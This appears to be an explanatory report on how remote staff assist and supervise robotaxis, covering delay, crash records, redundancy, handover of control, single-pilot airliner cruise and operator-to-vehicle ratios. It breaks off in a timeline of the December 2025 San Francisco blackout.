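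The companies' delay figures are only loosely comparable because nobody set a common method for measuring them. A company that timed only the network would report a much shorter delay than one that timed the whole path from camera to screen.

Markey also asked how long it takes from the vehicle's request "until a human begins interaction", and then from the person's input until the vehicle acts (quoted in Aurora, 2026). The delays in the report cover only transmission, but for an assistant, nearly all of the wait is the time the person takes. If an assistant overseas takes five seconds to look at the scene and choose an answer, and the network delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the answer is based on a picture that is 5.5 seconds old when it reaches the car. The network accounts for about a tenth of that, so halving its delay would hardly help. Having the car check the scene again before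 it moves would help, because a traffic light can change in 5.5 seconds.

### The 300-millisecond threshold

Senator Edward J. Markey's office compares the companies' figures with a threshold of 300 milliseconds, which comes from a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, who tested remote driving in a simulator. In February the office wrote that a delay this small "can reduce driving performance", and in the March report that it could "make remote driving dangerous". The February wording is more cautious, since a delay can make driving measurably worse without making it dangerous, and the danger depends on speed. In 300 milliseconds a car covers 1.3 meters at 10 mph and 8.7 meters at 65 mph.

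The threshold also applies to remote drivers. The Markey report acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, which six of the seven companies say they use. Tesla, the only one of the seven whose remote staff drive on public roads, gave no delay figure. For remote driving, the threshold should be compared with the total delay in both directions, because the driver experiences both. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds, though its staff do not drive.

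### Driving a real car from a screen

A newer experiment suggests that removing most of the network delay would not make remote driving easy. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people, mostly students with little experience of remote operation, drive a car-sized electric vehicle around a course in a parking lot. The course, about 40 meters by 10, included a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line. The drivers sat beside the course and looked at a monitor. Each drove one lap with each of three views:

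- video from one forward camera and two side cameras
- a picture built from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as if seen from 7 meters above the vehicle
- forward video combined with a lidar picture from directly overhead

All three views also showed the path that the vehicle would take at the current steering angle.

| Average per lap | Cameras | Lidar | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
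| Usability rating (out of 100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload rating (out of 100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time (seconds) | 149 | 168 | 144 |
| Collisions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line (centimeters) | 45 | 28 | 27 |

People clearly preferred the combined view. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that it "maximizes safety margins", but their collision figures do not support this. Drivers hit slightly fewer things with cameras alone, and the differences between the views could be due to chance. The only statistically significant performance difference was that people finished faster with the combined view than with lidar alone. The researchers also removed about 7% of the measurements as outliers before running the tests, which is a doubtful choice in a safety study because a driver's most erratic moments are the ones that cause harm.

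Everyone averaged more than one collision per lap, even though they drove at well under walking pace and the video transmitter added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay. The researchers did not measure the total delay, so lag from the camera and screen may have caused some of the collisions, and inexperience surely contributed. But a driver who cannot see the corners of the vehicle will hit things however short the delay is.

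### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

Tesla told Markey that remote employees may drive a robotaxi only as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, and that they work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, according to Futurism. By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes with a remote employee driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two most recent, both from August. The last column assumes a delay of 300 milliseconds for illustration because Tesla has not disclosed its actual delay.

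| Crash | What the car hit | Speed | Distance covered in 300 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 27 cm |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV, with a concrete mixer on the car's other side | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
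| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster in an alley, with a utility pole opposite | 1 mph | 13 cm |

Delay could have contributed to the first two. A car at 9 mph needs about 1.2 meters to brake to a stop, and a 300-millisecond delay would double that distance even if the driver reacted instantly. Delay is a poor explanation for the other three, in which the car was barely moving. Those drivers more likely misjudged where the car's edges were or never saw the obstacle, much like the students in the parking lot.

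None of the crashes did much damage. Electrek lists a minor injury from the fence crash, and Tesla reported only property damage in the other four.

Engadget, following TechCrunch, put the safety monitor "behind the wheel" in the two crashes that had one aboard. Tesla's January report, which NHTSA (2026) published, mentions a "safety monitor" but does not name a seat. Neither does Tesla's July narrative, as summarized by Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. The monitor was more likely in the passenger seat, where all of Tesla's Austin monitors sat in July 2025 and nearly all still did in January 2026. The seat matters because a monitor at the wheel could have steered away from the barricade.

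The form's operator field does not reliably show who was driving. In January Tesla entered "None", even though its narrative describes a remote employee driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that Tesla entered a remote operator in only three of the five reports and listed the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. An analyst using only these fields would blame the software for two crashes that a person caused.

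Tesla's crash reports cover only crashes, so Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often takeovers go wrong. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be an alarming rate, but five in 50,000 would be a good one for cars stuck in awkward places. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in, and Tesla called the number a trade secret.

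Motorhead adds that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote employee driving. This mostly reflects a difference in policy, since Waymo says its staff have never driven a car remotely on public roads. A company that forbids remote driving avoids such crashes but has to leave a stuck car in place until the software finds a way out or a crew arrives.

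### The school bus in Austin

Remote advice can also go wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a five-lane street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on such a street. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

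Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

Distance is the easiest cause to rule out. Novi is nearly 1,900 kilometers from Austin, but a signal covers that in about 10 milliseconds, and Waymo's usual delay for US staff is 150 milliseconds. Because the car was standing still and the stop arms were out before and after the assistant answered, only a delay of many seconds could have misled the assistant. An assistant in Austin with the same screen would probably have had the same trouble.

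The prompt is a more likely cause. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could answer either one. An assistant who saw a bus but no lit signal would answer "No", and so would one who was unsure whether the yellow vehicle was a school bus. Separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option that kept the car waiting, would have made a hasty answer less likely and shown investigators what the assistant had misjudged.

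A poor view may also have contributed to the error. Cars passing between the Waymo and the bus could have hidden the stop arms, and flashing lights look dark in some frames. The traffic may also have been misleading, because four drivers had just gone past as if the signals were off. Those drivers had a direct view with no delay and still broke the law, so being on the street does not guarantee the right decision. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account in March.

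Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after Austin's school district reported that the company's cars were passing stopped buses. On January 12 the software correctly stopped, which was the hard part. A wrong "no" from the assistant could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have made the car wait a minute, so the car should have needed much stronger evidence to leave than to stay.

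### Advice the vehicle can refuse

The companies defend remote assistance mainly by saying that the vehicle does all the driving and can reject bad advice. May Mobility told Markey that its assistants have no access to steering, brakes or speed, and that the software must approve every suggestion. In the usual sequence, according to Motional's letter, the car detects a situation it cannot resolve, stops, and sends the assistant the scene with a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it determines that the way is clear.

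Motional also offered some evidence that the need for help with unusual stationary obstacles is falling. They accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

The companies have the stronger argument about delay. A quarter-second lag in the video does not endanger a stationary car that checks its surroundings again before moving. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant's video was out of date. The newsletter Changing Lanes adds that remote assistance is not new and is different from remote driving, a distinction missing from much of the outcry over Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

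A car can reject advice that contradicts something it has detected, such as a pedestrian in the planned path. But when it requests help because it is unsure about something, as in the school bus case, it has no basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard therefore works well against collisions with visible objects but badly against mistakes in interpreting a scene. Companies hire people to make those interpretations, such as whether a bus is loading children or a police officer is waving traffic through.

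Some assistants can do more than approve a plan. Motional's can direct a vehicle to move or to stop safely at an emergency scene, though the software still carries out the maneuver. None of this is supervision in Koopman's sense. *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* reports that Waymo's staff advise only when asked and do not passively watch live video. About 70 of them are on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so they could not watch every car at once.

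### When the link fails

A car that loses its link to the console has to stop, much as a robot does when a technician lets go of the enabling switch. For example, the console can send a short message several times a second to confirm the connection, and the car stops by itself if too many go missing.

Choosing how many missing messages should stop a car means trading needless stops against time without supervision. At ten messages a second, with one in ten lost at random (about the worst packet loss that Cauchi and colleagues usually saw on 5G), a car that stopped after three missing messages in a row would stop needlessly about every two minutes. Waiting for five would cut that to about once every three hours, but the car would travel for half a second without supervision, or 5.6 meters at 25 mph. Real losses bunch together when a building blocks the signal, so a company would have to wait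 longer or accept more stops.

Remote driving needs the strictest rule because nobody is driving when the link drops. A car that waits half a second and then brakes hard stops in about 3.7 meters from 10 mph and 14.5 meters from 25 mph. This is a good argument for Tesla's 10 mph cap, whatever the company's delay turns out to be.

With remote assistance, the software is still driving, so it can do better than braking. The companies described to Markey similar plans for reaching a minimal risk condition. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, then come to a controlled stop. Nuro's cars come to a safe state after a total loss of connection. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

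Markey's office reads the automatic stop as an admission that the vehicles rely on remote staff. The vehicles do need remote staff to keep the service running, but the stop does not prove that they need them for safety. Motional says it stops a disconnected car out of caution and to keep track of its fleet. The office's stronger objection is that the vehicle must find a safe place to stop without help, when it may have requested help because it could not identify its surroundings. A car that has mistaken a railroad crossing for an ordinary junction may stop on the tracks, and with the link down no one can tell it to move. If a problem cannot be solved remotely, Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send a crew.

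## Second operators and duplicate controls

A robotaxi that stops by itself when its link fails has a backup for its remote staff. A backup counts as redundancy only if it can do the whole job and start within the time available. A crew that needs ten minutes to arrive is a backup for a car stuck behind a fallen tree, but not for one rolling toward a pedestrian.

| Form of redundancy | Example | Protects against | Does not protect against |
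|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | The other airline pilot | One person's lapse, mistake or collapse | A false reading that both people believe |
| Second set of controls | A driving instructor's brake | A failed control, or one that is out of reach | Two people giving opposite commands |
| Second channel | A satellite link beside a radio link | The loss of one link | A power failure that stops both |
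| Automatic fallback | A car that stops when its link drops | An operator who cannot act | A situation that the designers did not foresee |

Designers also have to choose whether one operator can act alone or both must agree. Suppose two monitors each independently miss 1 danger in 10. If either can stop the car, they miss 1 in 100, but the car also stops whenever either gives a false alarm. If both must press stop, they miss 19 in 100. One person should therefore be able to stop a car, but a risky move may justify requiring two. When Waymo's car sent a question about the school bus in Austin, one assistant's "No" was enough for it to drive past. Asking a second assistant separately might have caught the mistake, though both would have read the same confusing question.

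### What a second watcher adds

The figure of 1 in 100 holds only if the two people's misses are independent. If a fifth of each person's misses come from a cause that affects both, then both miss 2 of every 100 dangers for that reason. Each also misses 8 for reasons of their own, and these misses coincide 0.64 times in 100 (0.08 × 0.08). In total, both people miss the same danger about 2.6 times in 100.

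missed by both = s × m + ((1 − s) × m)²

Here m is the share of dangers each person misses, and s is the share of those misses with a common cause. Reliability engineers call s the beta factor.

| Who is watching | Dangers missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| One person who misses 10 | 10 |
| Two such people with no shared causes | 1 |
| Two such people, a fifth of misses shared | 2.6 |
| Three such people, a fifth of misses shared by all | 2.1 |
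| Two such people, a tenth of misses shared | 1.8 |
| One such person and a machine that misses 20, with no shared causes | 2 |

Adding a third operator barely helps, because some causes of missed dangers affect every operator at once. Halving these shared causes helps more and requires no extra staff. A machine that misses twice as many dangers as a person is also a better second monitor than another person, as long as its misses are unrelated to the first operator's.

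Two people watching the same screen share its blind spots, and if the picture freezes, both are misled. They also get bored together if they watch the same quiet road for 40 minutes. Having a second person can itself make each less attentive, because each may believe the other is watching. If that belief raised each person's misses from 10 to 27 in 100, the pair would do no better than one attentive person alone.

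Companies can make two operators less likely to be distracted at the same time by staggering their breaks and giving them different things to look at. Uber removed the second employee from its test cars before the Tempe crash. That employee had a laptop to attend to but would not have been distracted by the driver's phone.

### The Predator crash near Nogales

On April 25, 2006, a US border-patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft was a Predator B, which has a 66-foot wingspan and can weigh up to 10,000 pounds. Its operators had every form of redundancy listed in the first table.

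The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. A pilot from the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew from the first console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could switch control to the second, which changed the function of one lever.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
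|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle.

During the flight the first console locked up. The pilot phoned an instructor in a building across the ramp, then moved to the second console and switched control to it. A checklist told him to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching, which meant pushing one lever forward. He did not use the checklist because he was in a "hurry", according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. He switched control with that lever in the middle, which closed the fuel valve and stopped the engine.

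The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not use them. Another screen listed several warnings without ranking them, and every fault set off the same tone. The second console had not locked up too, but he could not easily tell. The NTSB concluded that a quick diagnosis should have let him restart the engine.

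The pilot sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, a preset loop it flies by itself until someone restores the connection. Without its engine, the aircraft was running on batteries. To save power, it had switched off its satellite link and its transponder, which reports its position to air traffic control. It glided down until the ground station lost radio contact. The software could not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine.

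| Backup | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Second console | Its lever cut off the fuel, and its main display did not show that the engine had stopped |
| Second person | The pilot did not ask a technician who was present to help, and the instructor was in another building |
| Satellite link | The aircraft turned it off to save the battery |
| Automatic route | It needed a working engine |

The stopped engine caused both the emergency and the last two failures. On paper the satellite link and the automatic route were independent of the consoles, but both depended on an engine that either console could turn off.

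The consoles may also have shared a fault. The station's log showed nine lockups in three months, including two before takeoff on the day of the crash. Staff usually cleared them by switching the system off and on. After the last lockup before takeoff, they swapped the main circuit boards of the two consoles and launched the aircraft. The NTSB noted that such a swap may move the fault to the backup.

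The second console's satellite control was already out of order, and the agency had no list of the equipment that had to work before a flight. Faults in backups tend to go unnoticed because nobody uses them. If a backup breaks once in 1,000 hours on average and someone checks it every 100 hours, it is out of order about 5% of the time. Daily checks would cut that to about 1%.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. He had been allowed to fly only on the condition that an instructor was present. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console lacks this lever, and 27 on the Predator B. But the design deserves more blame than that finding suggests. In July 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone had stopped after a switch between consoles, although that crew restarted it. A checklist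 is weak protection against a lever whose normal position at one console stops the engine at the other, because it works only if someone under stress remembers to use it every time.

### Handing over control

Crashes like this one suggest that only one station should command a function at a time, and that everyone involved should know which one. They also suggest that control should pass only when the receiving operator has accepted it and that station's controls match what the machine is doing.

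At Nogales, the pilot knew which console had control, but its lever was not set to match the open fuel valve. On AirAsia 8501, both pilots were flying at once with unlinked sidesticks, and the captain never announced that he had control.

Emergency stops are an exception. If the machine is safe when stopped, every station can have a live stop button, because operators don't have to agree on who is in charge before pressing it.

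Transferring control is harder when a station has failed and cannot hand it over. The other station must then be able to take control without a handover, but this also makes it possible for someone to take control silently, as a co-pilot did on Air France 447. Announcing the change at both stations reduces that risk, provided other alarms do not drown it out.

Engineers can use a checklist to make the controls match, but this leaves the job to the operator. After the Nogales crash, the designers proposed blocking a transfer while the two consoles' levers did not match. The NTSB could not judge the change because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the details. Such a block would have kept the engine running, but it would also have left the pilot at a frozen console until he found the mismatched lever. That delay is tolerable for an aircraft that can hold its course by itself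 but dangerous for a car in traffic.

Process-control engineers often prefer bumpless transfer, in which the machine keeps doing what it was doing and the new station's controls have no effect until the operator deliberately moves them. With bumpless transfer at Nogales, the fuel valve would have stayed open even if the pilot had forgotten the lever. Remote driving has the same problem. If a robotaxi gets stuck halfway through a left turn and a remote driver takes over with the console's wheel centered, a car that copied the console would immediately straighten its wheels.

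The NTSB also recommended that a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equal safety, be readily available whenever the drone flew. It reasoned that one pilot could manage routine flights but that an emergency could quickly overload that person.

### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Aircraft makers have proposed a similar staffing change for airliners. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, so long flights would need fewer pilots. Current EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

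EASA paid a group of researchers led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to find out whether the change could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a literature review, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleepiness and boredom. The other used an A350 simulator to see how a lone pilot handled routine flying and failures. The solo period lasted 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needed to wake up and hear a briefing.

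Airline pilots already fly alone at times. EASA's guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, with another 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The proposed solo period is more than three times as long as the nap.

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The workload was comfortable or lower, and the pilots flying reported boredom throughout. As in the vigilance experiments, the problem in normal flight was having too little to do.

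The resting pilot is not a ready backup either. People think poorly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no loss of performance from it, and crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test left out the most important delay, the time needed to wake and return. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again afterwards.

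A rule that makes the woken pilot wait before helping would be hard to follow. Most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty with such a rule, and several called it unrealistic, especially if the woken pilot was the captain.

Some emergencies leave no time to wake anyone. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. When Air France 447's captain reached the cockpit, less than two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was already falling.

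**Incapacitation.** A pilot who falls ill may slump over the controls or just become confused. In a 1971 study that simulated the less obvious kind of incapacitation, the pilot's colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the standard a replacement must meet.

Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for 7.5 minutes on average, five times too long. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all. Software could ask the pilot to press a button at intervals, like the dead-man devices in trains. Matching the 90-second average would take a prompt about every three minutes, or 50 in one solo period, and a confused pilot might still press the button. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but they may not be reliable in poor light or when the pilot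 wears sunglasses. The researchers found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation.

Even a healthy pilot may need the toilet during the solo period, which lasts two and a half hours. Pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand over to a colleague who may be barely awake.

A lone pilot's workload could become high during a complicated system failure, though it varied a lot between crews. When a passenger had a medical emergency, pilots who woke their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot came back. This single case is weak evidence of how often lone pilots make mistakes, but it shows how a second pilot can catch one. Software could catch some errors of this kind, for instance by comparing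 an airport's weather and runway with what the aircraft needs, but Rutten and colleagues judged that with current technology it could not check every task and decision.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently show that solo cruise is as safe as cruise with two pilots. This is weaker than a finding that solo cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, and the sleepiness experiment was small. But a small experiment could not have shown that solo cruise was safe either, because the failures that matter most are rare. The manufacturers have to supply the missing evidence if they want the rule changed.

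### How the manufacturers and unions responded

In February 2023, before the study ended, Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reported that Airbus and Dassault wanted solo cruise to be allowed, with limits such as barring pilots who had medical conditions or too few flying hours. EASA was considering it for as early as 2027, and the industry hoped it would ease a shortage of pilots. Airbus told The Independent that new tools would let crews organize their time in the cockpit better. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, quotes a lawyer for the American pilots' union ALPA who says Airbus also presents solo cruise as a remedy for fatigue.

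Airbus's fatigue argument has some merit because the second pilot gets a longer chance to sleep. Rutten and colleagues agreed that pilots would have more opportunities to rest but could not say whether they would be less tired overall. ALPA responds that countries with tired pilots should improve their rest rules.

Unions treated the study as a vindication. According to the magazine FLYER, the European Cockpit Association said the finding could not be clearer. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argued in a paper for the 2025 assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation body, that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. That claim goes further than the study, which found only that no available system does so. Pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers have sales at stake, but the study supports the unions' main point about cross-checking.

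ALPA's president credits the campaign with stalling the plan. Francis reports that supporters of solo cruise did not submit a paper to the ICAO assembly. The study, published a few months earlier, probably contributed as much as the campaign.

EASA decided that new cockpit technology must first be shown to be useful in aircraft with two pilots, according to its summary of the project. This is a good test because the software and the second pilot would be watching the same person. Airlines could count what each missed and how often both missed the same thing, which the calculation for two watchers depends on.

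The plan has not moved since. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task, now called "smart cockpits", as on hold, so solo cruise in 2027 is very unlikely. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson as saying that "one pilot means no backup". During solo cruise the backup pilot would be aboard but asleep, and could take many minutes to become useful.

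In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration said it would stop granting exemptions that let one person fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two pilots, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Over 18 years, those jets had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certified for one pilot. This suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit built for two, but the comparison does not measure what a second pilot adds, because one pilot was flying in both groups.

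### When software or a remote person counts as a backup

Software is often a better backup than a person for actions that must be fast and are easy to define. Rutten and colleagues assume that an aircraft approved for solo cruise would avoid other aircraft and start an emergency descent by itself. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have been such a backup at Tempe, because it did not depend on Uber's software to recognize the pedestrian.

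Software is a poor backup for other software's misjudgments because it may repeat them. A robotaxi's main program and its fallback may share cameras and training data, so both could mistake a stopped school bus for a delivery truck. Automatic fallbacks also tend to depend on the rest of the machine working, as the Predator's lost-link route did.

A remote person can back up someone on site only if the remote person is already watching or something other than the on-site person raises the alarm. A remote assistant who only answers a car's questions therefore cannot back up a safety monitor who has fainted, but a remote supervisor with live video and a stop button can, as far as communication delay allows. A pilot on the ground could likewise back up an airliner's pilot if an incapacitation detector raised the alarm. The ground pilot might be working in daylight on the other side of the world,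 and so would not share the tiredness of a night flight.

The weak point of remote operation is the communication link. A ground pilot could help if the pilot in the cockpit collapsed, because the aircraft's radios would still work. But an electrical failure might both cause the emergency and cut the link, as the stopped engine did at Nogales. A remote operator therefore cannot replace the last person aboard unless the machine can also reach safety by itself. A robotaxi can often do this by stopping, but an airliner has to find a runway and land.

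## How many systems one operator can supervise

The supervision ratio is the number of systems one operator is responsible for at a time. It is part of the operator's position because a remote supervisor can back up someone on site only while watching the right machine. A supervisor who divides an hour evenly among ten cars watches each one for about six minutes and leaves it unwatched for the rest, whereas a safety driver is in the car the whole time.

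Attention limits how many systems one operator can supervise when the operator has to notice trouble unprompted. When the operator's job is to answer questions from the systems, the limit is the time available to answer them when too many arrive at once.

### Watching several cars

Suppose a supervisor looks at each screen in turn for two seconds. In the Tempe crash, a remote supervisor would have had about 2.2 seconds to start braking. If recognizing the pedestrian and pressing a button together take one second, the supervisor has to look at the right screen within the remaining 1.2 seconds.

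chance of looking in time = (time per screen + time to spare) / (number of screens × time per screen)

The result cannot exceed 100%. The last column of the table instead shows the case where the supervisor has ten seconds to spare, such as when a car is heading slowly toward a closed road.

| Cars watched | Chance with 1.2 seconds to spare | Chance with 10 seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
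| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 53% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 60% |
| 43 | 4% | 14% |

With three cars, the supervisor misses almost half of the fast hazards but none of the slow ones. This supervisor never gets bored and understands every scene at a glance, so a real person could miss more. However, people can notice movement on a neighboring screen from the corner of an eye, which could help them miss fewer.

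### Fan-out

Many machines need attention only now and then. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure for these in 2003, which they called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts one neglect time plus one interaction time, and it occupies the operator only for the interaction. The operator can therefore handle as many machines as there are interaction times in a cycle:

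fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A delivery robot that runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help has a fan-out of 11, meaning one operator can supervise 11 such robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other ten keep running, and the first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the last.

Real machines do not always need attention one at a time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and Paul Mitchell accounted for the time machines spend waiting for the operator. A machine waits while the operator works out what is going on, is busy with other machines, or has not yet noticed that it needs help.

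number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose each robot waits 20 seconds for the operator to get oriented, 40 seconds in line behind other robots and 60 seconds before the operator notices it. Those 2 minutes of waiting reduce the number of robots the operator can manage from 11 to four, since 10 / (1 + 2) + 1 is 4.3. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drone control, including the waiting times cut the estimated number of drones by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting.

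A robot waiting in a queue doesn't take any of the operator's time, so an operator could supervise more than four robots if it were acceptable for some to stand idle. Counting waiting time makes sense where waiting is dangerous, as it is for a drone low on fuel or a car stopped in an intersection.

Fan-out also assumes that a person or a system can tell when the neglect time is over. This assumption fails when a robotaxi makes a mistake without registering low confidence.

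### A pool of assistants

Waymo's February 2026 figures of about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars come to roughly 43 cars per assistant. If all the cars were running, each could receive at most

70 assistants × 3,600 seconds / 3,000 cars = 84 seconds of help an hour

That would keep every assistant busy every second. At 30 seconds a request, each car could ask for help about once every 21 minutes.

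Waymo's figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars are only a rough guide to the real workload. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the police, and the 3,000 include parked cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, which at an average of 20 mph would put only about 1,200 cars on the road at a typical moment. Dividing the assistants' total time by the miles driven gives at most about 10 seconds of help per mile, without the need to estimate how many cars are on the road.

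This ratio is good evidence against the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars. Human Progress (2026) also cites it as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations without human input. That is probably true, but the ratio shows only how seldom the cars take up an assistant's time, not how often they should have requested help.

Waymo's assistants work from a general pool rather than each having a fixed set of cars. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, they return to the pool after each request, which usually takes seconds. Tesla's remote staff also take requests from a queue and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them.

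The advantage of a pool is that the assistants are rarely all busy at once. The Danish mathematician Agner Erlang worked out the effect for telephone exchanges in 1917:

average wait = chance that everyone is busy × average request time / (number of assistants − average number busy)

When requests take 30 seconds each and assistants are busy 80% of the time, a car waits two minutes on average if one assistant handles a fixed set of cars, but about a tenth of a second if 70 assistants share all the cars.

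| Requests per hour to 70 assistants | Share of their time needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6,720 | 80% | 0.1 seconds |
| 7,560 | 90% | 1 second |
| 7,980 | 95% | 5 seconds |
| 8,316 | 99% | 39 seconds |
| 9,240 | 110% | Grows by 6 minutes every hour |

The wait for an operator barely changes until the pool of operators is nearly fully occupied, and then it grows very quickly. A company that monitors only its average waiting time would get little warning.

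Waymo is normally well inside the safe part of the table. It told Markey that its assistants answer requests within seconds on average, and that the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. But Waymo does not disclose the number of requests, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much spare capacity its assistants have.

The model also assumes that cars ask for help independently of each other, but a single event can make every car need help at once. Waymo forecasts the number of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage, which works as long as the day resembles earlier ones. If all 3,000 cars asked for 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the 70 assistants would take 3,000 × 30 / 70 seconds, or about 21 minutes, to clear the queue.

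### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation helped cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

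The timeline combines what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals fail |
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters are sent to the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help rise far above the usual number |
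| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car in the way of firefighters, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with autonomous cars than at any other time that day |

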